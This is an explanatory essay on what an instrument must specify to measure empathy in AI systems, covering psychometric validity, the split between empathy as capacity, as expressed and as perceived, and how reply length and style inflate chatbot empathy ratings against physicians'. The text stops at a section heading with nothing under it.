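# What an instrument must specify to measure empathy or understanding in an AI system

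## Psychological tests and why AI systems strain them

A psychological test is a procedure for assessing a property of a person that nobody can observe directly, such as depression, self-esteem or skill at mathematics. The tester collects a sample of behaviour under set conditions, turns it into a number by a set rule, and infers the property from the number. Psychometrics, the study of how to build such tests and how far to trust them, developed around human test-takers. Researchers now give many of the same tests, including tests of empathy, to conversational AI systems. The resulting scores look just like human scores, but their meaning depends on assumptions that testers of humans seldom had to spell out.

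### From answers to a score

Psychologists call a property that they infer from behaviour a *construct*. Empathy is a construct because people can't observe it directly. They infer it when someone puts down the phone as a friend starts to cry, or rings again the next day. An *item* is a single question, statement or task in a test, and a *score* combines the responses to the items using a scoring rule. The *instrument* is the whole measuring procedure, from the definition of the construct to the scoring rule.

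The Questionnaire of Cognitive and Affective Empathy shows the steps. *Online Moral Disengagement*, a study of antisocial behaviour on the internet, used it with participants. Nineteen of the questionnaire's 31 items concern understanding other people ("I find it easy to put myself in somebody else's shoes") and twelve concern being moved by them ("I get very upset when I see someone cry"). Respondents rate each statement on a four-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and total scores range from 31 to 124.

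The scoring rule matters as much as the items. *Empathy and Its Relationship With Social Functioning in Individuals at Ultra-High Risk*, a study of people whom clinicians consider at raised risk of psychosis, scored the same 31 items on a five-point scale from 0 to 4. A total of 62 averages two points an item, which is the midpoint of that scale but only one step above the bottom of the four-point scale from 1 to 4. A total on the empathy questionnaire is therefore hard to interpret without the scoring rule.

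### Reliability and validity

A test can be perfectly reliable without being valid. *Reliability* is the consistency of scores when the measurement is repeated. *Validity*, in its basic sense, is whether the scores support what people conclude from them. A bathroom scale that always shows two kilograms too many is perfectly reliable, but every reading is wrong. Validity still requires some reliability, since nobody could learn their weight from a scale whose readings jumped by ten kilograms at random.

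Repeating a questionnaire is awkward because people remember their earlier answers. Psychologists therefore often treat the items as repeated attempts to measure the same property and check how well they agree. The usual index, Cronbach's alpha, is closer to 1 when people who score high on one item also tend to score high on the others. In the psychosis study, alpha was 0.83 for the whole questionnaire, 0.85 for the items on understanding and 0.72 for the items on feeling. These figures are respectable, but alpha measures only consistency. Thirty-one well-matched items that measured good manners instead of empathy would also produce a high alpha.

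Whether the faulty scale is valid depends on what the reading is for. Because it adds two kilograms to every reading, it will give the wrong answer to a traveller checking a suitcase against an airline's limit. It will still correctly show a patient whether their weight has risen since last week, since the extra two kilograms are in both readings and cancel out.

Modern test theory also ties validity to how people interpret and use test scores. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick wrote that validity is "not a property of the test or assessment as such" but of the meaning people give a score and the actions they base on that meaning. A mathematics test that places pupils in the right course next year may be a poor way to judge their teachers, so each use needs its own evidence. The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing*, which three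 American professional bodies have published jointly since 1966, takes the same view. A revision was on track for public comment in early autumn 2026, according to the June 2026 *President's Message* of one of those bodies, the National Council on Measurement in Education. Theorists still dispute whether "validity" should cover both what a score means and whether a use of it is justified. For a test of empathy, the central matter is *construct validity*, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named construct.

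Messick used "score" for any summary of regularities in performance, and allowed that scores may describe groups, institutions or objects as well as persons, so his theory does not rule out scoring a computer program. But in his account a score also depends on who responds and in what setting, and whether its meaning in one population carries over to another is a standing empirical question. An instrument that works on adults may fail on children, and software differs from adults much more than children do.

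### What empathy consists of

Psychologists disagree about the exact definition of empathy, but many accept at least the three components that Weisz and Cikara distinguish in *Strategic Regulation of Empathy*. *Cognitive empathy* is recognising what another person thinks or feels, *affective empathy* is sharing that person's feeling, and *motivational empathy* is caring about their welfare and being moved to help.

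Their example is a parent with an upset child. If the child has fought with a friend, the parent probably understands the distress, feels some of it and wants to cheer her up. If the child is upset because she can't have a second bowl of ice cream, the parent still understands her distress and wants to cheer her up, but probably shares less of it, so affective empathy has weakened while the other two components remain.

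The components also predict different things. In studies of doctors and other carers reviewed by Weisz and Cikara, sharing patients' feelings may raise the risk of burnout, particularly when it turns into personal distress, whereas concern for patients is associated with a lower risk. In one negotiation experiment, taking the other side's perspective helped people strike a good bargain, but feeling concern for the other side hurt their results. A single empathy score combines components that can predict opposite outcomes, and a reader cannot tell from the score which components produced it.

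Researchers don't even agree on which component of empathy an item measures. One widely used questionnaire has seven items on "empathic concern", meaning warmth and compassion for people in trouble. Weisz and Cikara count empathic concern as the motivational component, while the psychosis study counted the same seven items as affective empathy. Both choices are defensible, but two researchers who each report "affective empathy" may have measured different things.

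### Three ways of measuring it in people

Most empathy research relies on questionnaires that people fill in about themselves. One is the Interpersonal Reactivity Index (Davis, 1980), which has 28 items in four groups of seven: taking other people's perspectives, identifying with fictional characters, concern for others, and one's own distress when others suffer. Respondents mark how well each statement describes them. Eckerd College's *Interpersonal Reactivity Index* describes the perspective-taking items as measuring a *reported* tendency. People who think well of themselves, or who have never noticed how little they listen, may overrate their perspective-taking.

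Tasks with right answers avoid that weakness. In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, participants look at a photograph of a pair of eyes and choose which of four descriptions fits the person's state of mind. They no longer have to judge their own skill, as Heyers, Schrödter and colleagues (2025) point out in *(State) empathy*. The same review also reports the criticism that naming an expression is only one part of cognitive empathy, and that the test leaves out the further reasoning about why a person feels as they do.

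A task also needs a source for its right answers. *Empathic accuracy in individuals at ultra-high risk for psychosis* uses a version of the Empathic Accuracy Task cut from 40 videos to four to save time. In each video, someone tells a personal story, and their own ratings of how positive or negative they felt serve as the answer key. The participant watches and turns a dial to rate the same feelings. The score is the correlation between the two sets of ratings, which is 1 when they rise and fall in perfect step. A participant who rates every moment too negatively by the same amount still gets a perfect score, because a constant error doesn't change the correlation.

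The remaining method is to ask somebody else. *All for One*, a study of moral reasoning in childhood, used the Griffith Empathy Measure, in which parents rate their child on 23 items, each from –4 to 4, for a total between –92 and 92. Parents have watched the child for years and in many situations, which no laboratory task can match. But they see only behaviour, and their ratings also reflect how generously they judge.

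These human instruments often leave out information that a user needs. Heyers and colleagues distinguish empathy as a trait, a person's stable general capacity, from empathy as a state, the expression of that capacity in a particular situation. Stress, mood or a distracting task can alter the state. They list 22 self-report measures and find that most empathy instruments do not specify which of the two they measure. Researchers who study people can partly fill such gaps with common knowledge, for example that the respondent had a childhood, has a body, remembers last week and will be the same person tomorrow.

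### What changes with a language model

A *language model* is a computer program that produces text. Its developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and train it on an enormous quantity of writing, most of it by people. At each point in the writing, the network gives a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next, and the training procedure adjusts the values to make the one that actually came next more probable. To write, the program picks a likely next fragment, adds it to the text and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models.

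A *prompt* is the text a model responds to. A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that the organization running the service places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. A bereavement charity might instruct the model to acknowledge feelings before offering advice, while an airline might instruct it to keep every reply to two sentences. The same model would then get different empathy scores for its replies to the same message from a grieving customer.

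Language models are trained on human writing that includes a great deal of empathic language, such as letters of condolence, novels, advice columns and forum threads in which strangers comfort each other. The training text very probably also includes published empathy questionnaires and their scoring rules. Developers then usually have people compare answers and mark the ones they prefer, and train the model further to make answers of the preferred kind more likely. If the judges like warmth, the model's answers become warmer, so it is unsurprising that readers often rate AI answers as more empathic than human ones.

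Decades before this problem arose with AI systems, Messick described how some test-takers do well for reasons unrelated to the construct, often because the material is familiar. A musician who already knows the piece in a sight-reading exam will play it fluently, and the examiner will learn nothing about the musician's sight-reading. With people this happens by accident, and the examiner can prevent it by choosing an obscure piece, but training a language model produces familiarity with what empathic people write.

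Each way of measuring human empathy has a different problem when applied to an AI system. When a woman agrees that she gets upset at the sight of someone crying, she is drawing on occasions when she saw someone cry, even if she remembers them badly. A model that picks "agree" may be reproducing the answer people usually give, or the one human judges liked. A task with right answers is no longer a good test if the answers were in the training text. Observers who read a model's replies are judging wording, which training shaped, and they haven't watched the model for years, as a parent who rates a child on the Griffith scale has watched the child.

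None of this rules out some kind of empathy in a model. Training on text could produce real cognitive empathy along with the vocabulary, because a system that has correctly inferred what a widow feels can more easily predict the next line of her letter. Training could also produce the vocabulary with much less understanding of what people feel. Both kinds of system might get the same score on the same test, so the score alone would not distinguish them. What must a test specify before its score can count as a measure of empathy in such a system?

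## Defining empathy separately from how it is displayed

Anyone who builds a test of empathy must first write down a definition of empathy that doesn't refer to the test's score, because otherwise the test can never be wrong.

In many studies of AI empathy, people read a chatbot's reply and rate how empathic it is, say from 1 to 5. Suppose a researcher defines empathy as whatever earns a high rating. A developer then puts "I'm so sorry you're going through this" at the start of every reply, and the average rises from 3.4 to 4.1. By that definition the system has become more empathic, and nobody can object that a stock phrase misled the raters, because they can't be mistaken about a property that consists of their own ratings. The average may still be imprecise because the researcher asked too few people, but adding raters would fix that.

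Empathy must be defined as something other than the rating before any rating can be too high, just as a bathroom scale that adds two kilograms is faulty only because weight is something other than the number on the dial. With a separate definition, a researcher can ask whether a stock phrase raised the ratings while the system's empathy stayed the same. This could happen because length, tone and the label identifying the author can all change ratings.

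Ratings may still be good evidence of empathy, just as a hand on the forehead is decent evidence of a fever. Raters can also be wrong about empathy even if it isn't a private feeling. For example, a researcher could define it as accuracy in identifying what people feel, and raters could still misjudge how accurate a system is.

### Three possible targets

Researchers use the word "empathy" for at least three properties. One is a capacity or state of the system itself, such as an ability to work out what a person feels. Cuadra, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Empathy?*, quote a strict definition of this kind from Sober and Wilson. By that definition, Ana empathizes with Ben's grief if and only if Ben feels grief, Ana believes that he does, and this causes Ana to feel grief for Ben. Ana could meet these conditions without saying anything, and a letter of condolence wouldn't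 prove that she had felt anything. If Ana is a language model, a tester can check whether it identifies Ben's grief correctly, but can't determine from its replies alone whether it feels grief.

Another target is *expressed empathy*, the empathic content in what a person or system says, regardless of what produces it. A coder can record whether a reply acknowledges a feeling or offers unrequested advice without judging the author's inner life. Cuadra and colleagues write "display" rather than "express" for chatbots because the roots of "express" suggest that something internal is coming out. Their caution is reasonable, although a researcher can also keep "express" and state that it implies nothing about internal states.

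*Perceived empathy* is the empathy that a reader or recipient attributes to the author. It depends on the reader as well as the text, since the same reply can strike one widow as kind and another as glib. A study can specify this target briefly. In a footnote to *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) define "AI empathy" as interactions that users perceive or experience as empathic. They do not assess whether the systems have empathy of any kind.

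The three properties can form a causal chain, in which a capacity shapes what the system says and the words shape what the reader perceives. Either link can fail. A system prompt that demands brevity may prevent a system from expressing most of what it understands, and a tender reply may seem unfeeling to its reader because it resembles a form letter. Perceived empathy can also rise for reasons unrelated to capacity, so it is weak evidence of capacity unless the researcher has ruled those reasons out.

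### From an everyday word to a scoring rule

Social scientists have spent decades measuring contested ideas such as democracy and ideology. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that people who evaluate generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images, should use the social scientists' method, which has four levels. The *background concept* is the whole range of meanings people attach to a word. Researchers narrow it to a *systematized concept*, an explicit definition that connects the word to things they can observe. From this definition they build *measurement instruments*, such as guidelines for human raters and rules for adding up their answers. They then apply the instruments to produce the *measurements*.

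The main example is text that demeans social groups. The everyday idea covers every group and every kind of insult, so a researcher first chooses particular groups and a definition of demeaning text. The researcher then draws observable signs from the research literature, such as sentences that equate a group with an animal or a disease, defines a count for each sign, and specifies that the counts add up to the total amount of demeaning text. The researcher decides whether linguists, members of the groups or hired online workers will do the counting, and writes their instructions, only after settling these definitions.

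Keeping the definition separate from the instrument also helps distinguish two kinds of mistake. A list of patterns that omits common slurs is a mistake in the definition, while a bug that leaves one of the counts out of the total is a mistake in the instrument, and the definition may still be fine. The people best placed to notice the missing slurs may be unable to read the code, but they can still join the argument about the definition, which Wallach and colleagues consider an advantage of their method.

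Their method also requires the definition to explain how the concept either causes the observable signs or consists of them. An ability to work out feelings causes a system to identify them correctly more often, whereas expressed empathy consists of features of the replies. A reply that doesn't acknowledge the user's feelings therefore contains less expressed empathy by definition, but it is only fallible evidence about the system's ability to work out those feelings.

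Wallach and colleagues think that machine-learning researchers often turn an everyday word into an instrument without first defining it precisely. They cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models. Both relied on online workers who were given only a general definition of a stereotype and had to decide for themselves whether, say, a true generalization about a group counts as one. Researchers who ask raters only "How empathic is this reply?" leave the same gap. One rater may reward accuracy and another warmth, and the average then mixes the two in unknown proportions.

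*Position* argues from examples and doesn't count how often the jump occurs. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a count. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models at leading conferences up to 2024. A *benchmark* is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Of the articles, 78.2% defined the phenomenon their benchmark was meant to measure. But 47.8% of those definitions concerned phenomena whose meaning is contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity.

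These figures depend on the reviewers' judgement. Where two reviewers coded the same article, their agreement averaged 0.52 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The benchmarks also cover reasoning, programming and other subjects, so the percentages describe the field as a whole, not empathy tests in particular. Still, they suggest that benchmarks with no definition are less common than benchmarks whose definitions leave the dispute open.

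Bean and colleagues advise researchers to define the phenomenon precisely, state what they have left out, and measure its components separately. When there is no consensus on a definition, they suggest also stating what the phenomenon is not, for example that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning. The definition used in an empathy test could likewise specify that agreeing with someone is not the same as understanding them.

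### Cognitive empathy worked through

A usable definition of cognitive empathy, limited to feelings, might be how accurately a system identifies the feeling a writer reports, across wordings of the message and styles of reply that leave the feeling unchanged. The writer's report serves as the answer key, so the correct answer doesn't come from the system or a panel of raters. Varying the wording of the message keeps a system from scoring well by relying on giveaway words such as "lonely", and varying the style of the reply keeps warmth from raising the score.

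Even this definition does not fully determine how to score a system. Suppose a tester writes each of 100 messages in four wordings, and a system answers 300 of the 400 correctly, an accuracy of 75%. One system could reach that figure by getting every wording of 75 messages right and every wording of the other 25 wrong. Another could reach it by getting exactly one wording of each message wrong. If a message counts only when the system gets all four wordings right, the first system scores 75% and the second scores zero. The definition has to state whether a feeling that a system recognises in some wordings but misses in others counts as recognised.

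Suppose someone writes, "My brother got the job in Toronto. I helped him pack all weekend. The flat is very quiet now." When the researcher asks what they felt, the writer answers "lonely". Four replies to this message show that accuracy and warmth can vary independently.

| Reply | Tone | Score for accuracy | Likely rating for warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You must be proud of him, but it sounds so lonely there without him. I'm glad you told me." | Warm | 1 | High |
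| "You're lonely without him." | Curt | 1 | Low |
| "What wonderful news! You must be over the moon, and I'm so happy for you both." | Warm | 0 | High |
| "Good for him. You must be pleased." | Curt | 0 | Low |

Comparing a curt reply that gets the feeling right with a warm reply that gets it wrong can show whether a test measures accuracy or warmth, because the two properties rank those replies in opposite orders. Comparing a warm, correct reply with a curt, mistaken one can't show this, because the first is better on both measures. A test without any curt, correct replies paired against warm, mistaken ones would give full marks to a judge who noticed only tone. Most people would probably prefer a warm, correct reply to a curt, correct one, and with good reason, but that preference is not about the ability in the definition.

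The answer key is also imperfect, because writers can mislabel their feelings and a short message may not contain enough to go on. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) used a collection of self-reported emotions in which human readers matched the writer's own label only about half the time. It tested five small models from 2024: two Llama models, two Gemma 2 models and Ministral 8B. The models rarely chose the writer's word when they could answer with any word, but all of them reached roughly 40% or more after a change to the procedure. That result looks poor compared with 100% but fairly good compared with the human 50%, so a specification should include what human readers achieve on the same messages. It should also state whether "sad" earns any credit when the writer said "lonely".

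*Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) uses "cognitive empathy" differently, to mean the ability to generate appropriate responses to a user with a given background and emotional experience. It separately compares the models' guesses about emotions with people's own reports. The ability to respond appropriately is closer to expressed empathy, and the curt, correct reply about the brother might well not count as appropriate. Two studies of "cognitive empathy" could therefore rank the same systems differently without either having made an error.

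Removing the obvious surface cues is not enough either. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) includes a benchmark of paired replies, balanced for length and with formulaic apologies toned down, that were intended to differ in real acknowledgement of the person's feelings. This removes some of the ways warmth can pass for empathy, but the reference ranking still comes from people who rated each reply from 1 to 5. If those raters did not know what the person felt, they could still have given the higher rating to a fluent acknowledgement of the wrong feeling.

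### Do people who feel more empathy also express more?

The distinction between capacity and expression would matter less if people with more empathy reliably expressed more of it, because a researcher could then measure the expression and infer the capacity. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment, called Lend an Ear, that tests this in people.

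In one study, 968 adults in the United States first answered two questionnaires about how empathic they generally are. Each then held three text conversations, of about four minutes each, with a language model that played someone in trouble, such as a person who had lost a job or had a parent with cancer. Another run of the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, scored the participant's side of the conversation on six behaviours. Encouraging the other person to say more, validating their emotions and demonstrating understanding raised the score, while giving unsolicited advice, talking about oneself and dismissing the other person's feelings lowered it.

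Self-reported trait empathy explained between 0.0% and 0.4% of the variation in these scores, which corresponds to a correlation of at most about 0.06. Participants also reported after each conversation how much they had empathized with their partner, and those answers explained about 0.1%.

Expression, by contrast, was easy to change. Kumar and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to receive written feedback from an AI coach between conversations, and that group's overall score rose by 0.98 standard deviations. People's general capacity for empathy is unlikely to have grown nearly that much in a session of about 20 minutes, and the coaching wasn't meant to change what they felt. However, the same model ran both coach and scorer, and the coaching targeted the same six behaviours that were scored. As a check, 150 other people compared pairs of conversations and chose the one more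 likely to make someone feel heard. The ranking from their choices correlated at 0.75 with the model's scores. This is decent evidence that the scores measure expressed empathy, but it is not evidence of what anyone felt.

Weak measures may partly explain the near-zero link between trait and expression. The trait scores were self-reported, and the participants were poor judges of their own behaviour. After their conversations, 87% said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", while the model gave a comparable score to 9%.

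Random error can't explain much of the weak correlation between self-reported and expressed empathy. It shrinks a correlation by a factor equal to the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Even if both reliabilities were as low as 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.06 would point to a true one of about 0.12, which is less than 2% of the variation. Systematic error is a more serious possibility. If the questionnaires mostly record how people like to see themselves, real empathy may be more closely related to expression than the figures suggest. The scoring also penalizes advice, which Kumar and colleagues note often comes from a sincere wish to help, so someone who cared a great deal and showed it by suggesting a good employment lawyer would score badly.

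The experiment shows that a high score for expressing empathy in text conversations with a stranger doesn't indicate how much empathy people report having. It doesn't prove that feeling and expression are unrelated in people. Inferring capacity from expression is even less reliable for a language model, because its developers train it directly on the kinds of answers people prefer.

### Disputes over the definition

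Psychology has no agreed definition of empathy for an instrument to adopt. *Empathy: A Review of the Concept* (Cuff et al., 2016) examines 43 definitions, which differ on whether empathy is cognitive or affective, whether the empathizer's emotion must match the other person's, and whether the two people remain distinct in the empathizer's mind. *A transdisciplinary framework for empathy research* still finds very little agreement among scholars a century after the word entered English.

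Instruments for measuring empathy vary as much as its definitions. *Neuronal Correlates of Empathy* reports that Hall and Schwartz reviewed 489 studies of empathy and found 72 different instruments. The most common, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, appeared in only 36% of the studies. If all these instruments measured the same property, people who scored high on one should score high on the others. *Empathy: Assessment Instruments and Psychometric Quality*, a review of 23 instruments, found that three popular questionnaires correlated with other empathy measures at only 0.31 to 0.44, about as strongly as they did with measures of different but related constructs (0.27 to 0.45).

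Researchers who study AI systems have inherited this confusion over terms. *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) links recognition of a user's feelings to affective empathy, whereas Weisz and Cikara would call it cognitive. The same models can also be judged empathic or not depending on which component is measured. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) gave standardized psychological tests to several small and large language models and reports strong cognitive empathy, but affective empathy significantly below that of human participants.

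In *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*, Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2025) looked for practical harm from vague definitions of empathy by testing how well skill at one empathy task carries over to another. They took 18 tasks from nine English-language datasets, such as labelling the supportive behaviours in a counselling exchange or rating the empathy in a reply to a bereaved person. They trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, on one task and then on a second, and checked whether it did better on the second task than a model trained on that task alone. Pairing each task with each of the other 17 gave 306 combinations.

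Two members of the team rated every task on how detailed its definition of empathy was and how directly its labels matched that definition. A detailed definition does not guarantee labels that match it. The theory behind the Condolence dataset, for example, distinguishes six ways an observer can appraise another person's situation, but the annotators record only a single empathy rating, which leaves out most of that detail.

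Significant improvements were rare, and training on one empathy task often made the model worse at another. This suggests that tasks called "empathy" have less in common than their shared name implies. The best predictors of whether one task would help or harm another were differences in how detailed their definitions were and in how well those definitions matched the labels. Both were more useful than the amount of data or the similarity of the texts. The ratings of detail and match are two people's judgements, and good predictors needn't be causes, so the experiment doesn't establish that a better definition would produce a better model. It does show a measurable link between differences in definition and what models learn.

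Researchers can build a test without agreeing on the correct definition of empathy, as long as they state the one they use and nobody applies the scores to a different one. Cuff and colleagues repeat an earlier judgement that "there is no way to ascertain which definition is correct", but add that definitions can still be compared and their differences discussed. A summary from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) recommends often avoiding the word and naming the specific skill, emotion or behaviour instead. This is good advice for tests of AI systems, because a name like "accuracy in identifying self-reported feelings", though clumsy, is unlikely to make readers think the test measures compassion.

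### The objection that empathy lies in the relationship

Some researchers would reject separating empathy from its display. Suh and colleagues hold that empathy between people and AI systems happens in an interaction, through behaviour that the user can observe. They argue that self-report questionnaires are hard to apply to a chatbot because nobody can meaningfully interview it about its character, and that searching for inner states encourages people to credit software with human feelings. On their account, what matters is whether the user perceives that the system has understood them, regardless of whether it has any internal mechanism for sharing an emotion.

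Another advantage of the account is that recipients know things outside judges don't. The person whose brother has moved to Toronto knows that "You must be over the moon" is wrong, but a hired rater who sees only the message might accept it. A recipient's rating can therefore reflect accuracy as well as warmth.

Data from Suh and colleagues show that a recipient's perception of empathy depends on things outside the text. They collected 695 conversations between 109 office workers and general-purpose language models, in which the workers rated each reply. A single poor reply could lower the rating of a whole conversation. A classifier built on a language model predicted the workers' ratings on a five-level scale correctly 48.7% of the time. Limitations of the classifier may explain part of the shortfall, but the participants' explanations also revealed expectations that appeared nowhere in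 the conversation. Perceived empathy is therefore a different target from expressed empathy, and measuring either one doesn't establish what the system can do.

Perceived empathy is worth measuring in its own right, as long as the test is labeled as measuring perception. Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 American chatbot users who had perceived empathy from a chatbot. Most regarded sharing a feeling and caring about the person as essential to human empathy and absent from AI. Even so, chatbots' detailed understanding and helpfulness led participants to disclose more sensitive information than they otherwise would have. A researcher who wants to know how much people will confide in a chatbot may learn more from their perceptions of it than from a test of its abilities, but other uses will require measuring other things.

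In *Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS)*, Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues (2024) present a scale that they say measures empathy as users perceive it. They chose the user's viewpoint over an outside observer's. Users move a slider from 0 to 100 to show how far they agree with each of ten statements. Six concern emotional responsiveness, such as "The system sympathized with me", and four concern understanding and trust, such as "The system understood my needs". The total score is the average of the ten ratings.

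In one validation study, 100 people each watched an animated video of a system in use. A friendly robot that gave support during a board game averaged 75.5 on the empathy scale, and a plain smartphone app for logging moves averaged 33.0. The app scored only 17.7 on emotional responsiveness, so most of its total came from the statements about understanding and trust. Apparently, users can rate a tool as having some of what the scale counts as empathy because it does its job.

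Unlike the app, the robot also spoke, gestured and blushed. Schmidmaier and colleagues acknowledge that a humanlike design could raise the scores and that they didn't control for it. Not controlling for it would be a serious flaw in a test of the system's ability to understand people, because a blush adds nothing to understanding. But a score for perceived empathy should include the blush's effect, since the blush is part of what the user perceives.

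Defining the target as perceived empathy isn't circular, because the scale can still mismeasure that perception. All ten statements are positive, which may inflate scores from people who tend to agree with whatever they read. Agreement with "I trusted the system" may reflect a reputation for reliability, which few users would call empathy. The participants watched a video and imagined themselves in the scene, and people who had lived with the robot for a month might perceive it differently. A full specification would therefore state whose perception the score describes and after what kind of contact. A developer who gives a chatbot a gentler voice and gains ten points on the scale has good evidence that it seems more empathic to those users. To show that it also understands them better, the developer would need a test that scores an accurate reply, such as "You're lonely without him", above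 a mistaken one, such as "What wonderful news!"

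## How labels, length and style change empathy ratings

Empathy ratings depend on what a reply says and on its *presentation*, meaning features of the reply or its setting that can change while the target property stays the same. These include the reply's length, its style and the label identifying its author.

### A chatbot against physicians

Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known comparison, in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*. They drew 195 exchanges at random from a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer the public's medical questions. In December 2022 they gave each question to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. Three health professionals read each question with both answers, without knowing which came from the chatbot, and rated "the empathy or bedside manner provided" from 1 to 5.

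After averaging the three ratings, Ayers and colleagues found that 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers counted as empathetic or very empathetic, against 4.6% of the physicians'. But ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52. One person had splashed bleach in an eye and feared going blind. The physician wrote "Sounds like you will be fine", advised flushing the eye and gave the number for Poison Control. ChatGPT said it was sorry to hear about the accident, explained how to rinse the eye, listed the symptoms that need urgent care and added that blindness was unlikely. The physician's answer scored 2.33 for empathy and ChatGPT's 4.67. ChatGPT's answer was both more sympathetic and more thorough, so we can't tell from the scores how much each quality raised its rating.

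Ayers and colleagues acknowledged that the raters might have mistaken length for empathy, and they looked separately at the physicians' longer answers. The raters preferred the chatbot in 78.6% of all comparisons, in 71.4% of those where the physician's answer was longer than the median, and in 62.0% of those where it was among the longest quarter. However, this check didn't come close to comparing answers of equal length, because the longest quarter of the physicians' answers began at about 62 words, while three-quarters of the chatbot's answers had at least 168.

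The study has other weaknesses. The raters were co-authors. They saw the two answers side by side, which may have made a short answer look curt. The physicians were volunteers answering strangers, so their answers don't show how doctors write to their own patients.

Later comparisons mostly point the same way. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024. In 13 of them, raters found at least one chatbot significantly more empathic than the professionals. The two exceptions were both in dermatology. The reviewers could pool 13 studies of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 or GPT-4) and found an average advantage of 0.87 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). With a difference that large, a randomly chosen chatbot answer would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen human one about 73% of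 the time.

The results behind that average range from a human advantage of 0.99 standard deviations in one dermatology study to a chatbot advantage of 2.08 in a study of replies to patients' complaints. Sampling error explains almost none of this spread. Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures, usually a single question. The only one with a validated questionnaire found an advantage of just 0.15, but one study isn't enough to show that the questionnaire was the reason.

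*AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the same advantage in research that isn't limited to medicine. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that paper's pooled estimate as 0.54 standard deviations, from 19 effects that all favour AI. This is strong evidence that readers prefer the AI text, but it doesn't explain why. If most studies compare long replies with short ones, pooling them makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the effect of length.

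### How much of the gap is length

In one study from the review by Howcroft and colleagues, Soroudi and colleagues varied length directly. They had medical students rate answers to questions about breast reconstruction, including full and brief versions of ChatGPT's answers. The full versions scored significantly higher than the surgeons' and other clinicians' answers, but the brief ones did not. This suggests that length matters, though the study was too imprecise to show that the advantage disappears when answers are brief. Even for the GPT-4 answers that the review pooled, the confidence interval ran from slightly below zero to 1.75 standard deviations.

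In *Patient Perceptions of Empathy in Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses*, Chen, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) asked 45 people with current or past cancer to rate answers by physicians and by two early versions of Anthropic's Claude. They also calculated how much of the variation in ratings could be explained by answer length, separately for the physicians and each version of Claude.

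| Author of the answers | Average words | Average empathy rating (1–5) | Variation that length explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 100 | 2.01 | 1.5% |
| Claude V1 | 192 | 3.35 | 12.6% |
| Claude V2 | 152 | 3.72 | 1.1% |
| Claude V2, with a prompt to identify the patient's emotion first | 187 | 4.11 | 4.9% |

These data allow a rough estimate of how much length contributes. Among Claude V1's answers, an extra 100 words went with about 0.5 points more empathy. At that rate, the 93-word difference between Claude V1 and the physicians would account for 0.47 points of the 1.34-point gap in their ratings, or about a third. Among the physicians' answers, an extra 100 words went with only 0.06 points more, which would account for about 4% of the gap. Neither rate proves that adding words raises a rating, because longer answers also tend to contain more. Still, Claude V2 wrote shorter answers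 than Claude V1 and scored higher, so length can't be the whole explanation.

Data from Gueorguieva and colleagues support the same conclusion. In the first of their two studies, people with a background in psychology and three language models replied to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. The human replies averaged 234 words and an empathy rating of 3.71. GPT-4 Turbo's replies also averaged 234 words but were rated 4.18. Llama 3.1's replies averaged 147 words and were rated 4.14, while Qwen2.5's averaged 166 words and were rated 4.20. In this sample, the models' replies were rated higher than the human ones whether they were on average the same length or much shorter.

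Those averages match or favour the human writers, but nobody paired individual replies by length. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes an experiment with closer matching. Researchers prompted a chatbot to respond as a therapist, then found real therapy transcripts that matched its text in length, topic and complexity. When readers didn't know the source, they rated the AI text higher for empathy. However, the experiment used only three transcripts of each kind, so one unusually cold therapist could have produced much of the difference.

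Researchers can't ensure that responses are equal in length just by asking a model for a set length. Gueorguieva and colleagues gave the models a limit of 150 words, and GPT-4 Turbo exceeded it by an average of 84 words. The prompt that produced the highest ratings in Chen and colleagues' study asked for no more than 100 words, yet the answers averaged 187.

Comparing replies of equal length can also be unfair, because it takes words to acknowledge a fear, ask about it and offer reassurance. Cutting ChatGPT's answer about the bleach to the length of the physician's could remove sympathy as well as padding. A specification should therefore state whether the score describes a system's usual reply or what the system can express in a fixed number of words.

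### A template that readers like

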